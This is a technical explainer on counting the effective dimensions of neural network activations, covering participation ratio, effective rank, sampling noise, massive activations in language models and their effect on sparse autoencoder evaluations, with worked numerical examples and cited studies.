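$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{N^2}{N + N(N-1)r^2} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r^2}$$

| 100 neurons | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
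| PC1's share of the variance | 1% | 10.9% | 50.5% |
| Share of each other component | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 50.3 | 3.9 |

With $r = 0.5$, the participation ratio is 3.9, but the top four components hold only 52% of the variance. *Dimensionality in recurrent spiking networks* (Recanatesi, Ocker and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule of thumb that, in many settings, the participation ratio is roughly the number of components needed to explain 80% of the variance. Here, reaching 80% takes 60 components. The rule fails because one large eigenvalue dominates the sum of squares, which keeps the participation ratio low, while about half the variance is spread evenly over the other components.

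As $N$ grows, the participation ratio approaches a ceiling of $1/r^2$, which is 100 for a correlation of 0.1 and 4 for 0.5. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) derived this ceiling in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, a study of neurons in the taste area of the rat brain. They also worked out the case where the neurons form separate clusters.

Suppose there are $Q$ clusters of equal size, with correlation $r$ within each cluster and none between clusters. The covariance matrix then splits into $Q$ blocks, and each block behaves like a small layer of its own. There are $Q$ large eigenvalues instead of one, and

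$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{N}{1 + (N/Q - 1)\,r^2}$$

which approaches $Q/r^2$ as the clusters grow. Take 100 neurons in five clusters of 20, with $r = 0.5$. Each cluster contributes an eigenvalue of 10.5, so the first five components together hold 52.5% of the variance, about as much as PC1 alone held before. The participation ratio is 17.4, with a ceiling of 20. Because the five large eigenvalues are tied, PCA may return five mixtures of the clusters rather than one component for each.

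Mazzucato and colleagues tested the cluster formula on a simulated brain network with 30 clusters, adding neurons to the analysis from one cluster after another. The participation ratio rose steadily until every cluster had contributed one neuron, and then almost stopped rising, as the formula predicts. But the ratio averaged only about 8.7 during spontaneous activity, where the formula gives at least 30. They attribute the shortfall to having only 250 data points and to the neurons having unequal variances and correlations.

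### Many weak correlations

The covariance matrix of a layer with $N$ neurons has $N$ variances on the diagonal and $N(N-1)$ covariances off it, so in a large layer the covariances can make up most of the sum of the squared entries even if each one is tiny.

In the equal-correlation model, the participation ratio falls to half of $N$ when $(N-1)r^2 = 1$. This happens at a correlation of about 0.1 for 100 neurons, but at only 0.016 for 4,096 neurons. With 4,096 neurons, a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to see in a scatter plot of two neurons, reduces the participation ratio to about 364. PC1 then holds 5% of the variance, about 200 times the share of an average component.

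A few components can hold most of the variance even when the correlations are unequal or not positive on average. If we reverse the sign of 50 of the 100 neurons with $r = 0.5$, about half the correlations become −0.5 and the average correlation drops to almost zero. The eigenvalues don't change, because reversing an axis only produces a mirror image of the cloud. PC1 still has 50.5% of the variance, now with positive weights on half the neurons and negative weights on the other half. Recanatesi and colleagues similarly found that the participation ratio in simulated networks of spiking neurons could be very low even though the average correlation was weak.

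Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, give an exact formula for any covariance matrix:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{N}{1 + v^2 + (N-1)(m^2 + s^2)}$$

Here $v$ is the standard deviation of the neurons' variances, $m$ is their average covariance, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their covariances, each divided by the average variance. Only the covariance terms are multiplied by $N-1$, so they dominate in large populations if $v$, $m$, and $s$ stay the same as $N$ grows.

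They applied the formula to recordings of 125 to 520 neurons at a time from the visual cortex of mice. Within each state of brain activity, $s$ was more than nine times as large as $m$, so the participation ratio was low because of many varied correlations that mostly cancelled in the average. They extrapolated that the participation ratio would level off by a few thousand neurons, assuming that $v$, $m$ and $s$ stay constant as the population grows. This assumption held fairly well in a second set of recordings, from the frontal cortex, where they compared a prediction from 275 neurons with measurements of up to 10,000.

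Correlations can also shrink as a network grows, and the participation ratio may then have no ceiling. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks with random connections in which a typical covariance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Its square is proportional to $1/N$, which cancels the factor $N-1$, so the participation ratio settles at a fixed fraction of $N$. Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2025), in *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, write that even correlations of order $1/N$ have a crucial effect. They say the main contribution comes from the spread of the covariances, which can be much larger than their average. If every correlation were of order $1/N$, the effect would disappear in large networks, because the extra term in the denominator would vanish as $N$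 grows.

### Concentration without any covariance

Strong covariance produces a dominant component when the neurons' variances are similar, but a dominant component doesn't imply strong covariance. Suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated neurons, one with a variance of 91 and nine with a variance of 1 each. The covariance matrix is already diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the neurons' variances. PC1 is the high-variance neuron's axis, and it explains 91% of the total variance.

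Take a second layer of ten neurons, each with a variance of 10, where every pair has a correlation of 0.9. Its first eigenvalue is $10 \times (1 + 9 \times 0.9) = 91$, and the other nine are each $10 \times (1 - 0.9) = 1$. The two layers have the same eigenvalues, so no statistic based only on the eigenvalues of $C$ can distinguish them. Both have a participation ratio of about 1.2. In the formula from Dahmen and colleagues, the first layer's low participation ratio comes entirely from $v$ and the second's entirely from $m$. Transformer activations can resemble the first layer's, with a few coordinates holding most of the variance.

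One way to separate the two cases is to sort the neurons from highest to lowest variance and compare the running total of their variances with the cumulative explained variance of the components.

| Number kept | Components, either layer | Neurons, uncorrelated layer | Neurons, correlated layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% | 10% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 20% |
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

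By Schur's inequality, the curve for the components is never below the curve for the neurons. Any gap between the two curves requires covariance, and if they coincide everywhere, covariance contributes nothing to the concentration of variance.

The other test is to repeat PCA on the correlation matrix. In the uncorrelated layer, PC1's share falls from 91% to 10%, the same as every other component. In the correlated layer it stays at 91%.

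The two tests can disagree in intermediate cases. Suppose the neuron with variance 91 is still uncorrelated with the rest, but the nine small neurons are perfectly correlated with each other. The eigenvalues of $C$ are then 91, 9 and eight zeros. The two curves both start at 91% and are never more than 8 percentage points apart, because covariance affects only a small part of the total variance. In the correlation matrix, the nine small neurons form a PC1 with 90% of the variance, and the large neuron contributes nothing to it. The curves are better for explaining why PC1 of the covariance matrix is large, while the correlation matrix is better for checking whether the neurons are correlated at all. However, the correlation matrix gives a nearly silent neuron the same weight as a very active one.

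Standardising also can't recover the correlations the neurons would have had if their scales had been similar. In the recurrent networks that Clark and colleagues studied, neurons with a high gain also influence the others more. Dividing each neuron's activity by its scale afterwards doesn't undo that influence, so the participation ratio still depends on how unequal the gains were.

Both tests also need enough data, because uncorrelated neurons have nonzero correlations in any finite sample. For $N$ uncorrelated neurons and $n$ independent inputs, Pavlicev and colleagues give the expected variance of the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix as $(N-1)/n$. When $N = n = 100$, this is 0.99, the same value that a true correlation of 0.1 between every pair would produce with unlimited data.

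Mazzucato and colleagues dealt with this by building a comparison set from neurons recorded in different sessions, whose activity can be correlated only by chance. During spontaneous activity, each additional neuron raised the participation ratio by about 0.67 in the comparison set and by 0.60 in the real recordings. The real correlations lowered the increase per neuron by about 0.07, but most of the shortfall from 1, about 0.33, was also present in the comparison set.

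## How many components real networks use, and how to count them

The 100 neurons with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair had a participation ratio of 3.9, but it took 60 components to explain 80% of their variance. Either number could appear in a paper as the layer's dimension. Researchers also use several other counts, some with nearly identical names, and two counts of the same activations can differ by a factor of 100.

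### Thresholds and soft counts

The most direct method is to choose a share of the variance, often 90%, and count the components needed to reach it. The 90% figure is a convention, and the count can differ greatly between thresholds of 80% and 95%.

Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2020), in *Principal Component Networks*, used a different kind of threshold, counting every component with a variance above 0.1. In a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, a hidden layer of 450 neurons had just over 40 such components. This count depends on the scale of the activations, so doubling them all would raise it without changing the shape of the cloud of points. In a layer of 8,192 neurons from an image network, the count rose from about 50 to about 200 between the second and fifth passes through the training data. Waleffe and Rekatsinas suspected that the new directions were mainly noise, but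 larger activations would also have raised the count.

Soft counts avoid a cutoff by using the whole eigenspectrum. The participation ratio is one of them. Effective rank is another, and it treats the components' shares of the variance as if they were probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \text{effective rank} = e^{H}$$

The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the components share the variance. If $M$ components have equal shares and the rest have none, $H = \ln M$ and the effective rank is $M$.

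Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli, who defined effective rank in 2007, used singular values instead of eigenvalues, so $p_i = s_i / \sum_j s_j$. Papers use both versions, often under the same name. The singular-value version is always at least as large, because singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, and taking square roots reduces the ratio between large and small values.

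For the two neurons with eigenvalues 8 and 2, the shares of the variance are 0.8 and 0.2, which give $H = 0.50$ and an effective rank of 1.65. If the shares are computed from the singular values instead, they are 2/3 and 1/3, and the effective rank is 1.89. The participation ratio is 1.47. Some authors also use the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, here 10/8 = 1.25.

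| Count | Eigenvalues 8 and 2 | 100 neurons, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | 1.47 | 3.9 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 1.65 | 19 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 1.89 | 88 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 2 | 80 |

The four soft counts come in this order for any eigenspectrum, though they can tie. They differ in how much weight they give to low-variance components. The 100 neurons have one eigenvalue of 50.5 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.5. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, and the 99 small ones make up only about 1% of the sum of squares. They make up 91% of the sum of square roots.

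*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports that the queries, keys and values (the vectors that attention heads compute from each token) have low stable ranks in every layer of Llama 70B. It presents this as support for the idea that attention outputs lie on a low-dimensional surface. But the stable rank of centred activations is 1 divided by PC1's share of the variance, so it doesn't depend on how the remaining variance is divided among the other components. For example, the 100 neurons in the table have a stable rank of 2, but it takes 80 components to explain 90% of their variance.

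Results also depend on whether averaging comes before or after the effective rank is calculated. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) computes the singular values of the residual stream separately for each long prompt, averages them over prompts and training runs, and calculates a single effective rank from the averages. Suppose one prompt has singular values 3 and 0 and another has 1.5 and 1.5. Their effective ranks are 1 and 2, which average 1.5, but the averaged singular values, 2.25 and 0.75, give an effective rank of 1.75. Analysing prompts separately also leaves out variance between prompts.

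### What chance does to the eigenvalues

In any finite sample, chance correlations make the eigenvalues of even independent neurons unequal, and random matrix theory predicts how unequal. In lecture notes for physicists, Cocco, Monasson and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks*, give the result for $N$ independent neurons of variance 1 and $n$ independent inputs. If both numbers are large, nearly all the eigenvalues lie between

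$$\left(1-\sqrt{N/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{N/n}\right)^2$$

and follow a curve known as the Marchenko-Pastur distribution. With 1,000 neurons and 4,000 inputs, the range is 0.25 to 2.25. PC1 appears to have nine times the variance of the last component, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. With only 1,000 inputs, the range widens to between 0 and 4.

Sampling noise can also hide a real component. Suppose the activations of $N$ neurons, recorded over $n$ independent inputs, have a variance of $1+s$ along one direction and 1 along all others. Cocco and colleagues explain that PC1 carries information about that direction only if $s^2 > N/n$. With 1,000 neurons and 4,000 inputs, $s$ must exceed 0.5, so PCA would entirely miss a direction with a true variance of 1.4. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, finding a direction with a variance of 1.2 takes more than 100,000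 inputs.

They suggest keeping only the components whose eigenvalues are above the upper end of the range. The formula assumes independent inputs with equal variances. Standardising the neurons can make the variances equal.

Shuffling is a more flexible control:

1. Take the activation matrix and put each neuron's column in a random order, using a different order for each neuron. Every neuron keeps its own values, and therefore its mean and variance, but any remaining covariance is due to chance.
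2. Run PCA on the shuffled matrix, and repeat the whole procedure with, say, 100 different shuffles.
3. Compare the real PC1 with the 100 shuffled PC1s, the real PC2 with the shuffled PC2s, and so on. Stop at the first real component that fails to beat at least 95 of them.

Statisticians call this parallel analysis. John Horn's original version, from 1965, used random numbers instead of shuffled data.

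Shuffling also shows whether a large PC1 comes from covariance or from unequal variances. In the previous section, PC1 explained 91% of the variance in both ten-neuron layers. Given enough inputs, shuffling would leave PC1 at about 91% in the layer where one neuron had most of the variance, and reduce it to about 10% in the layer where the neurons were correlated.

The method has two weaknesses. First, shuffling doesn't change the total variance. If the real PC1 has half of the total, the other real components share only the remaining half, while the shuffled components after the first share nearly all of the total. Weaker real components can then fail the comparison. Second, with text, shuffling breaks up runs of similar tokens, so the shuffled matrix behaves as if it had more independent rows than the real one. Shifting each column by a different random number of rows instead, and moving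 values that fall off the end back to the start, keeps the values of neighbouring tokens together.

### Correcting the participation ratio

The 1,000 independent neurons have a true participation ratio of 1,000, but 4,000 inputs would give an estimate of about 800. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for this error:

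$$\frac{1}{\text{measured value}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{inputs}} + \frac{1}{\text{neurons}} + \frac{1}{\text{true value}}$$

The true participation ratio is the value you would measure with unlimited inputs and unlimited neurons of the same kind. If it is 100, then with 200 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the reciprocal of the measured value is about 1/200 + 1/1,000 + 1/100 = 0.016, so the measured value is about 62.

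To see where the first term comes from, suppose all the centred activation vectors have length 1. The participation ratio is then 1 divided by the average squared dot product over all pairs of inputs. If the true participation ratio is 100, the squared dot product of two different inputs averages 0.01. But the calculation also pairs each input with itself, which gives a squared dot product of 1. With 200 inputs, these self-pairs are one in every 200 pairs, and they raise the average from 0.01 to about 0.015.

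Chun and colleagues remove the error by leaving out self-pairs, for neurons as well as inputs. Subtracting the mean mixes every input into every other, so the full formula is longer and needs averages over groups of up to four different inputs. A small error remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

On artificial data with a true value of 50 and some added noise, the corrected value came close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. For 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the paper's rule predicts an uncorrected value of only about 29.

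For the language model test, they used a Llama 3 model with 4,096 coordinates per layer and 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They took the activation vector of each sentence's last token and analysed each language separately. When they recalculated the participation ratio of the last layer from random subsets of the sentences, the corrected value barely changed. Correcting only for the number of neurons worked as poorly as no correction, which makes sense because they had measured every neuron in the layer. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected values were much too low. These values still rose towards the middle layers and fell again, but finer differences between layers were lost. Although the corrected value is stable when sentences are left out, it could be quite different for longer texts or for a mixture of languages.

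The simple rule assumes that all inputs have activation vectors of similar length. If only 1% of the inputs have large activations, the first term behaves as though the dataset were 1% of its size, so 10,000 inputs count as about 100.

Even when estimated without error, the participation ratio can exceed the number of variables underlying the data, because it counts straight directions. The positions of a rider on a Ferris wheel have a participation ratio of 2, although a single angle determines them. Chun and colleagues also offer a local version, which counts directions only within small neighbourhoods of points, where a curve is almost straight. On artificial curved data with added noise, this version approached the true number of underlying variables as the neighbourhoods shrank.

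### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream

Wang and colleagues measured the singular-value form of effective rank at three places in language models, using 10 million tokens per measurement. If those tokens were independent, the Marchenko-Pastur range for 4,096 neurons would be only 0.96 to 1.04. When they repeated one measurement on five different samples of that size, the effective rank had a mean of 2,523 and a standard deviation of 0.4. They excluded a few tokens with extremely long activation vectors, since these can inflate the variance along certain directions.

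The effective rank was about 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output had an effective rank of 2,351 out of 4,096 dimensions at layer 7 and 2,654 at layer 23. The residual stream's effective rank at the same layers was 3,664 and 3,634.

The difference between attention and MLP outputs also appeared in the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen3 models. The figure for the residual stream is less consistent, and a value near 90% is common but not a general property of transformers. In Qwen3-8B, the residual stream's effective rank was 3,140 on Chinese text but 2,000 on computer code, below the attention output's 2,410. In Qwen3-4B, it was below the attention output's even on general English text (990 versus 1,122).

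To find out why attention outputs have a lower effective rank, Wang and colleagues looked at the last step of attention. The model joins the outputs of all the heads into one long vector $z$ and multiplies it by a learned matrix, the output projection $W^O$. The variance of the result along a direction $e$ has two factors:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{output along } e) = \|v\|^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(z \text{ along } v), \qquad v = W^O e$$

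A direction can therefore have low variance because the heads vary little along $v$ or because the matrix shrinks that direction. The spectrum closely followed the variance of the heads for the top components, but the matrix caused most of the decline at the low-variance end. The paper's explanation is that the heads write into overlapping parts of the residual stream. Each head can fill only a limited number of dimensions, and together the heads could fill all 4,096 only if none overlapped.

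They also tested how many components the model needs by replacing the activations at one place with their projection onto the top components and measuring how well the model still predicted the next token. On their scale, 0% is the model's loss (its prediction error) with the activations set to zero, and 100% is its original loss. Recovering 99% took 39.1% of the dimensions for the attention output, 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream. The 0% baselines differ, because zeroing the attention output removes one layer's contribution, while zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed up to that point. Stopping at 99% therefore probably leaves a much larger increase in loss for the residual stream, yet it still needs nearly all its dimensions.

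The low effective rank of attention outputs also affects sparse autoencoders. In one million-feature autoencoder trained on attention outputs, 87% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated over 10 million tokens. When Wang and colleagues started training from directions inside the space of the top components, instead of fully random ones, and changed the optimiser, the share of dead features fell below 1%. They do not establish exactly how low effective rank produces dead features.

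By contrast, Lee and Vijayan (2026) found in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* that just 30 components explained 40% to 90% of the variance of the residual stream in six language models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. Their prompts were much narrower than general text. For each of six tasks, such as naming antonyms or capital cities, they used 200 prompts with the same layout of five solved examples and a question.

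Narrow prompts probably explain some of the contrast, but the choice of counting method could produce much of it alone. Suppose there are 4,096 components, of which 30 share 40% of the variance equally and the other 4,066 share the rest equally. The effective rank computed from singular values is then about 3,750, or 92% of the full dimension. Even if the 30 components held 90% of the variance, the effective rank would still be about 2,470, or 60% of the full dimension.

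### What wider layers add

In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained small Llama-style models from scratch, varying the width of the MLP's hidden layer from one to eight times the width of the residual stream. They compared two ways of counting components on the same hidden layers, the participation ratio and the effective rank, both calculated from the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix.

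| Model size (parameters) | Participation ratio, narrowest → widest | Effective rank, narrowest → widest |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 11 → 46 | 112 → 975 |
| 130 million | 14 → 53 | 135 → 1,257 |
| 250 million | 20 → 80 | 221 → 1,777 |

An eightfold increase in width raised the participation ratio about fourfold and the effective rank eight- or ninefold. Jha and Reagen summarised the growth of each count as $\text{width}^\beta$, so doubling the width multiplies the count by $2^\beta$. Across the three sizes of model, $\beta$ was 0.88, 1.07 and 0.87 for effective rank, and 0.45, 0.60 and 0.41 for the participation ratio. They concluded that widening a layer mostly adds low-variance directions, while the number of high-variance directions levels off early.

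The exponents for the participation ratio are very uncertain. Their intervals are 0.45 ± 0.78, 0.60 ± 0.41 and 0.41 ± 0.67. Two of the three include 0, which would mean no growth, and all three include 1, which would mean growth in proportion to width. The individual values also fluctuate. In the largest model, the participation ratio was 65 at twice the width of the stream and 23 at six times. But the participation ratio had the lower exponent in all eight reported combinations of model size and normalisation method, so the difference between the counts is fairly convincing. The evidence that the number of high-variance directions levels off is weak, because the participation ratio quadrupled. The models are also small by current standards.

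Variance can also concentrate in a few components when training fails. With one placement of the normalisation step, the wider 250-million-parameter models became unstable, and nearly all the variance collapsed into one or two directions. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was above 1,400, compared with 27 for the narrowest version. Normalising the MLP's weights prevented the collapse and lowered perplexity to about 25.

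### Spectra without a natural cutoff

Asking how many components a layer uses makes most sense if the eigenvalues fall sharply at some point. Often they decline smoothly, in a way that researchers describe with a power law. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) defines this as

$$\lambda_j \propto j^{-\alpha}$$

where $j$ is the component's position in the order and a larger $\alpha$ means a faster decline. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, PC10 has a tenth of PC1's variance and PC100 has a hundredth. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the eigenvalues form a straight line, with no bend to mark where the important components end.

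Jha and Reagen write that Llama activations typically have an $\alpha$ of about 1.1 to 1.3. For an exact power law with $\alpha = 1.2$ and 3,072 components, 8 components explain half the variance, about 120 explain 80%, 470 explain 90%, 1,100 explain 95% and 2,460 explain 99%. The participation ratio is 15, and the effective rank is about 100 when computed from eigenvalues and about 1,970 when computed from singular values. All these numbers describe the same smooth curve, so which one to use depends on the purpose of the count, such as how much reconstruction error is acceptable.

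The exponent also determines whether the first few components keep their share of the variance as layers get wider. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the sum of the eigenvalues approaches a finite limit, and the share of the first few components settles at a fixed value. With $\alpha = 2$, PC1 has 60.8% of the variance at widths of 768, 2,048 and 3,072. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit, and the share of any fixed number of components shrinks towards zero. With $\alpha = 0.8$, PC1's share falls from 6.9% at width 768 to 4.9% at width 3,072. When $\alpha$ is just above 1, the shares settle extremely slowly. With $\alpha = 1.2$, the 470 components needed for 90% of the variance would grow to about 57,000 in an infinitely wide layer.

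Real spectra follow a power law only roughly. In the 250-million-parameter model with 3,072 hidden neurons, Jha and Reagen report a participation ratio of 29 and an effective rank of 717. A power law with that participation ratio would have an effective rank of only about 230, so the real layers seem to have more variance in their weakest components than they would under such a power law.

Untrained networks can also have power-law spectra, so a power law is not evidence that a network has learned anything. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) passed small photographs through four layers of 1,024 neurons with random, untrained weights. The spectrum of every layer was close to a power law, and the decline became slightly less steep with depth. For random layers without a nonlinear function, theory predicts that the activations have exactly the same exponent as the input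 data. Finding out how training affected a measured exponent would require running the same inputs through an untrained copy of the network and comparing the exponents.

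## When a few extreme activations dominate the first component

Wang and colleagues found that the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has an effective rank of about 90% of its full dimension. Delisle and Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component alone accounts for 97% of the variance in the same model's residual stream. Both figures are right, and they differ mainly because Delisle and Tan included a few tokens with enormous activations that Wang and colleagues left out.

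### Massive activations

In the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, a typical activation in the residual stream has a magnitude of about 0.2, while the largest is above 2,000. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a working definition of a massive activation as one whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the layer's median magnitude. For a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations at a layer of LLaMA2-7B met this definition.

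Massive activations appear in the same few coordinates whatever the input, and only at certain tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they appear only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also appear at some words, such as "and" and "of".

They appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B they emerge at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to one or two early blocks, usually MLPs. For the affected tokens in LLaMA2-7B, the MLP's output in coordinate $k$ is approximately

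$$\lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2$$

where $h$ is the token's rescaled vector on entering the MLP, $s$ is a fixed direction, and $\lambda_k$ is a fixed number that is very large for only a few coordinates. Because those coordinates have nearly the same $s$, they all become huge together and in fixed proportions. The massive activations of different tokens therefore lie along almost the same line, which makes it easy for one principal component to capture them. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks add values of the opposite sign and cancel them.

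The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, which pushes its vector towards $s$. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Researchers still disagree about exactly what triggers these activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single coordinate of the vector entering the MLP.

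The network depends on these extreme activations, but they carry almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its perplexity became infinite. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 when they instead set each activation to its average over 100 texts.

Massive activations are closely linked to attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the attention from later tokens regardless of their meaning. Before attention, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. If a vector has a few huge coordinates, rescaling shrinks all the others to almost nothing, so tokens with massive activations end up with nearly identical vectors. This gives attention heads a stable default target when nothing else in the text is relevant.

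Attention sinks can exist without massive activations, however. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and added a second normalisation step at the output of each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of attention sinks barely changed (46.0% to 44.7%) and perplexity improved slightly. Massive activations, and the large PC1 they cause, therefore seem to result partly from where designers place the normalisation steps.

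### How a few tokens produce a large PC1

Suppose a fraction $f$ of tokens have massive activations, which add the same vector $m$ to their ordinary activations. Along the direction of $m$, the tokens form two groups a distance $\|m\|$ apart, with the overall mean at $f\|m\|$ from the larger group. The separation adds this much variance:

$$f(1-f)^2\|m\|^2 + (1-f)f^2\|m\|^2 = f(1-f)\|m\|^2$$

If the ordinary activations have a total variance of $T$ and the added variance is large, PC1 points along $m$ and its share is about

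$$\frac{f(1-f)\|m\|^2}{f(1-f)\|m\|^2 + T}$$

In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activations average 2,557 and −1,507, so $\|m\|^2$ is about 8.8 million. Suppose the first token of every text has both values, and all 4,096 coordinates otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that $T$ is 1,024. If each text has 128 tokens, PC1 explains 98.5% of the variance. If each has 4,096 tokens, PC1 explains only 68%, because first tokens are rarer.

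PC1's weights in this example are 0.86 and −0.51 on the two massive coordinates and practically zero on the other 4,094. This is similar to the earlier ten-neuron layer, where one high-variance neuron made up most of PC1. The two massive coordinates have a correlation of almost exactly −1, yet they may be unrelated on every token except the first. Neither the large PC1 nor this correlation shows how the layer's neurons vary together on ordinary words.

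A coordinate that is large at every token doesn't dominate the first component, because centring removes the part of it that is the same for every token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found such a coordinate in a vision transformer.

### PC1 in ten language models

Delisle and Tan measured the residual stream in the middle layer of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. PC1's share of the variance ranged from about 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

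They also followed PC1 through every layer of Pythia-160M and of three untrained copies with random weights.

| Where in Pythia-160M | PC1's share, trained | PC1's share, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.4–4.6% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 3.8–4.4% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 4.1–4.6% |
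| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

At layer 3, PC2 has only 0.8% of the variance. PC1's share falls in the later layers, apart from an unexplained rise at layer 11, and the final normalisation reduces it to 6% by rescaling the long vectors. PC1's share never exceeds about 5% in the untrained copies, so the large PC1 must result from training. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also reports that variation in the middle layers is concentrated in a few directions before spreading out again, and identifies massive activations as the main cause.

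In Pythia-1.4B, the correlation between a token's PC1 score and the length of its activation vector was above 0.999 in absolute value. PC1 is therefore close to a measure of vector length in that model.

The same thing happens in some image models. In the vision transformer DINOv2-base, PC1 explained 96% of the variance across image patches. PC1 explained only 4% in a version trained with registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image.

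### What a high explained variance can hide

When an SAE reconstructs an activation vector, its error has one part along PC1 and another perpendicular to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up. Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance. If $U_1$ is the unexplained fraction of the variance along PC1 and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained fraction of all other variance, the unexplained fraction of the total is

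$$U = w\,U_1 + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so $U_1$ is close to zero and

$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}\,U$$

| Model | PC1's share | 1/(1 − w) | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | about 890 | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 32 | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 31 | 0.83% | 25.5% |
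| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 14 | 1.03% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 3.3 | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in every model measured. The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explains 99.96% of the total variance, but reconstructing only PC1 would already explain 99.89%. The SAE leaves about a third of the remaining variance unexplained.

To compare SAEs with PCA, Delisle and Tan set PC1 aside and gave PCA 64 more components, the same number of directions as their SAEs use for each token. In GPT-2, the next 64 components left 54% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token reduced this to 36%, while the SAE left 14%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 69%, 59% and 25%. Choosing PCA components for each token makes the comparison fairer, because an SAE also chooses its directions token by token. The SAE still has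 an advantage, since it chooses from four times as many directions.

### Why SAE features become unstable

Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model with different random seeds. They measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the language model's prediction error increased. They counted a feature as shared if another SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 47% of all features were shared, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones were.

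Their explanation is that an SAE can build PC1 in many ways. Let $v$ be PC1 and $u$ any unit vector perpendicular to it. The SAE can learn the two directions

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u$$

and combine them so that the parts along $u$ cancel:

$$a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

This works for any $u$ and any angle below 90 degrees. The main experiments used TopK SAEs, which limit how many directions are active but don't penalise how much of each one they use. Training therefore doesn't favour one exact solution over another, and different seeds give different features.

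The same cancellation makes these features look important. With $\theta = 60°$, removing one of the two directions causes a squared error of $a^2$, three quarters of which lies outside PC1. In four models, removing only the part outside PC1 from each of the top 50 features did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

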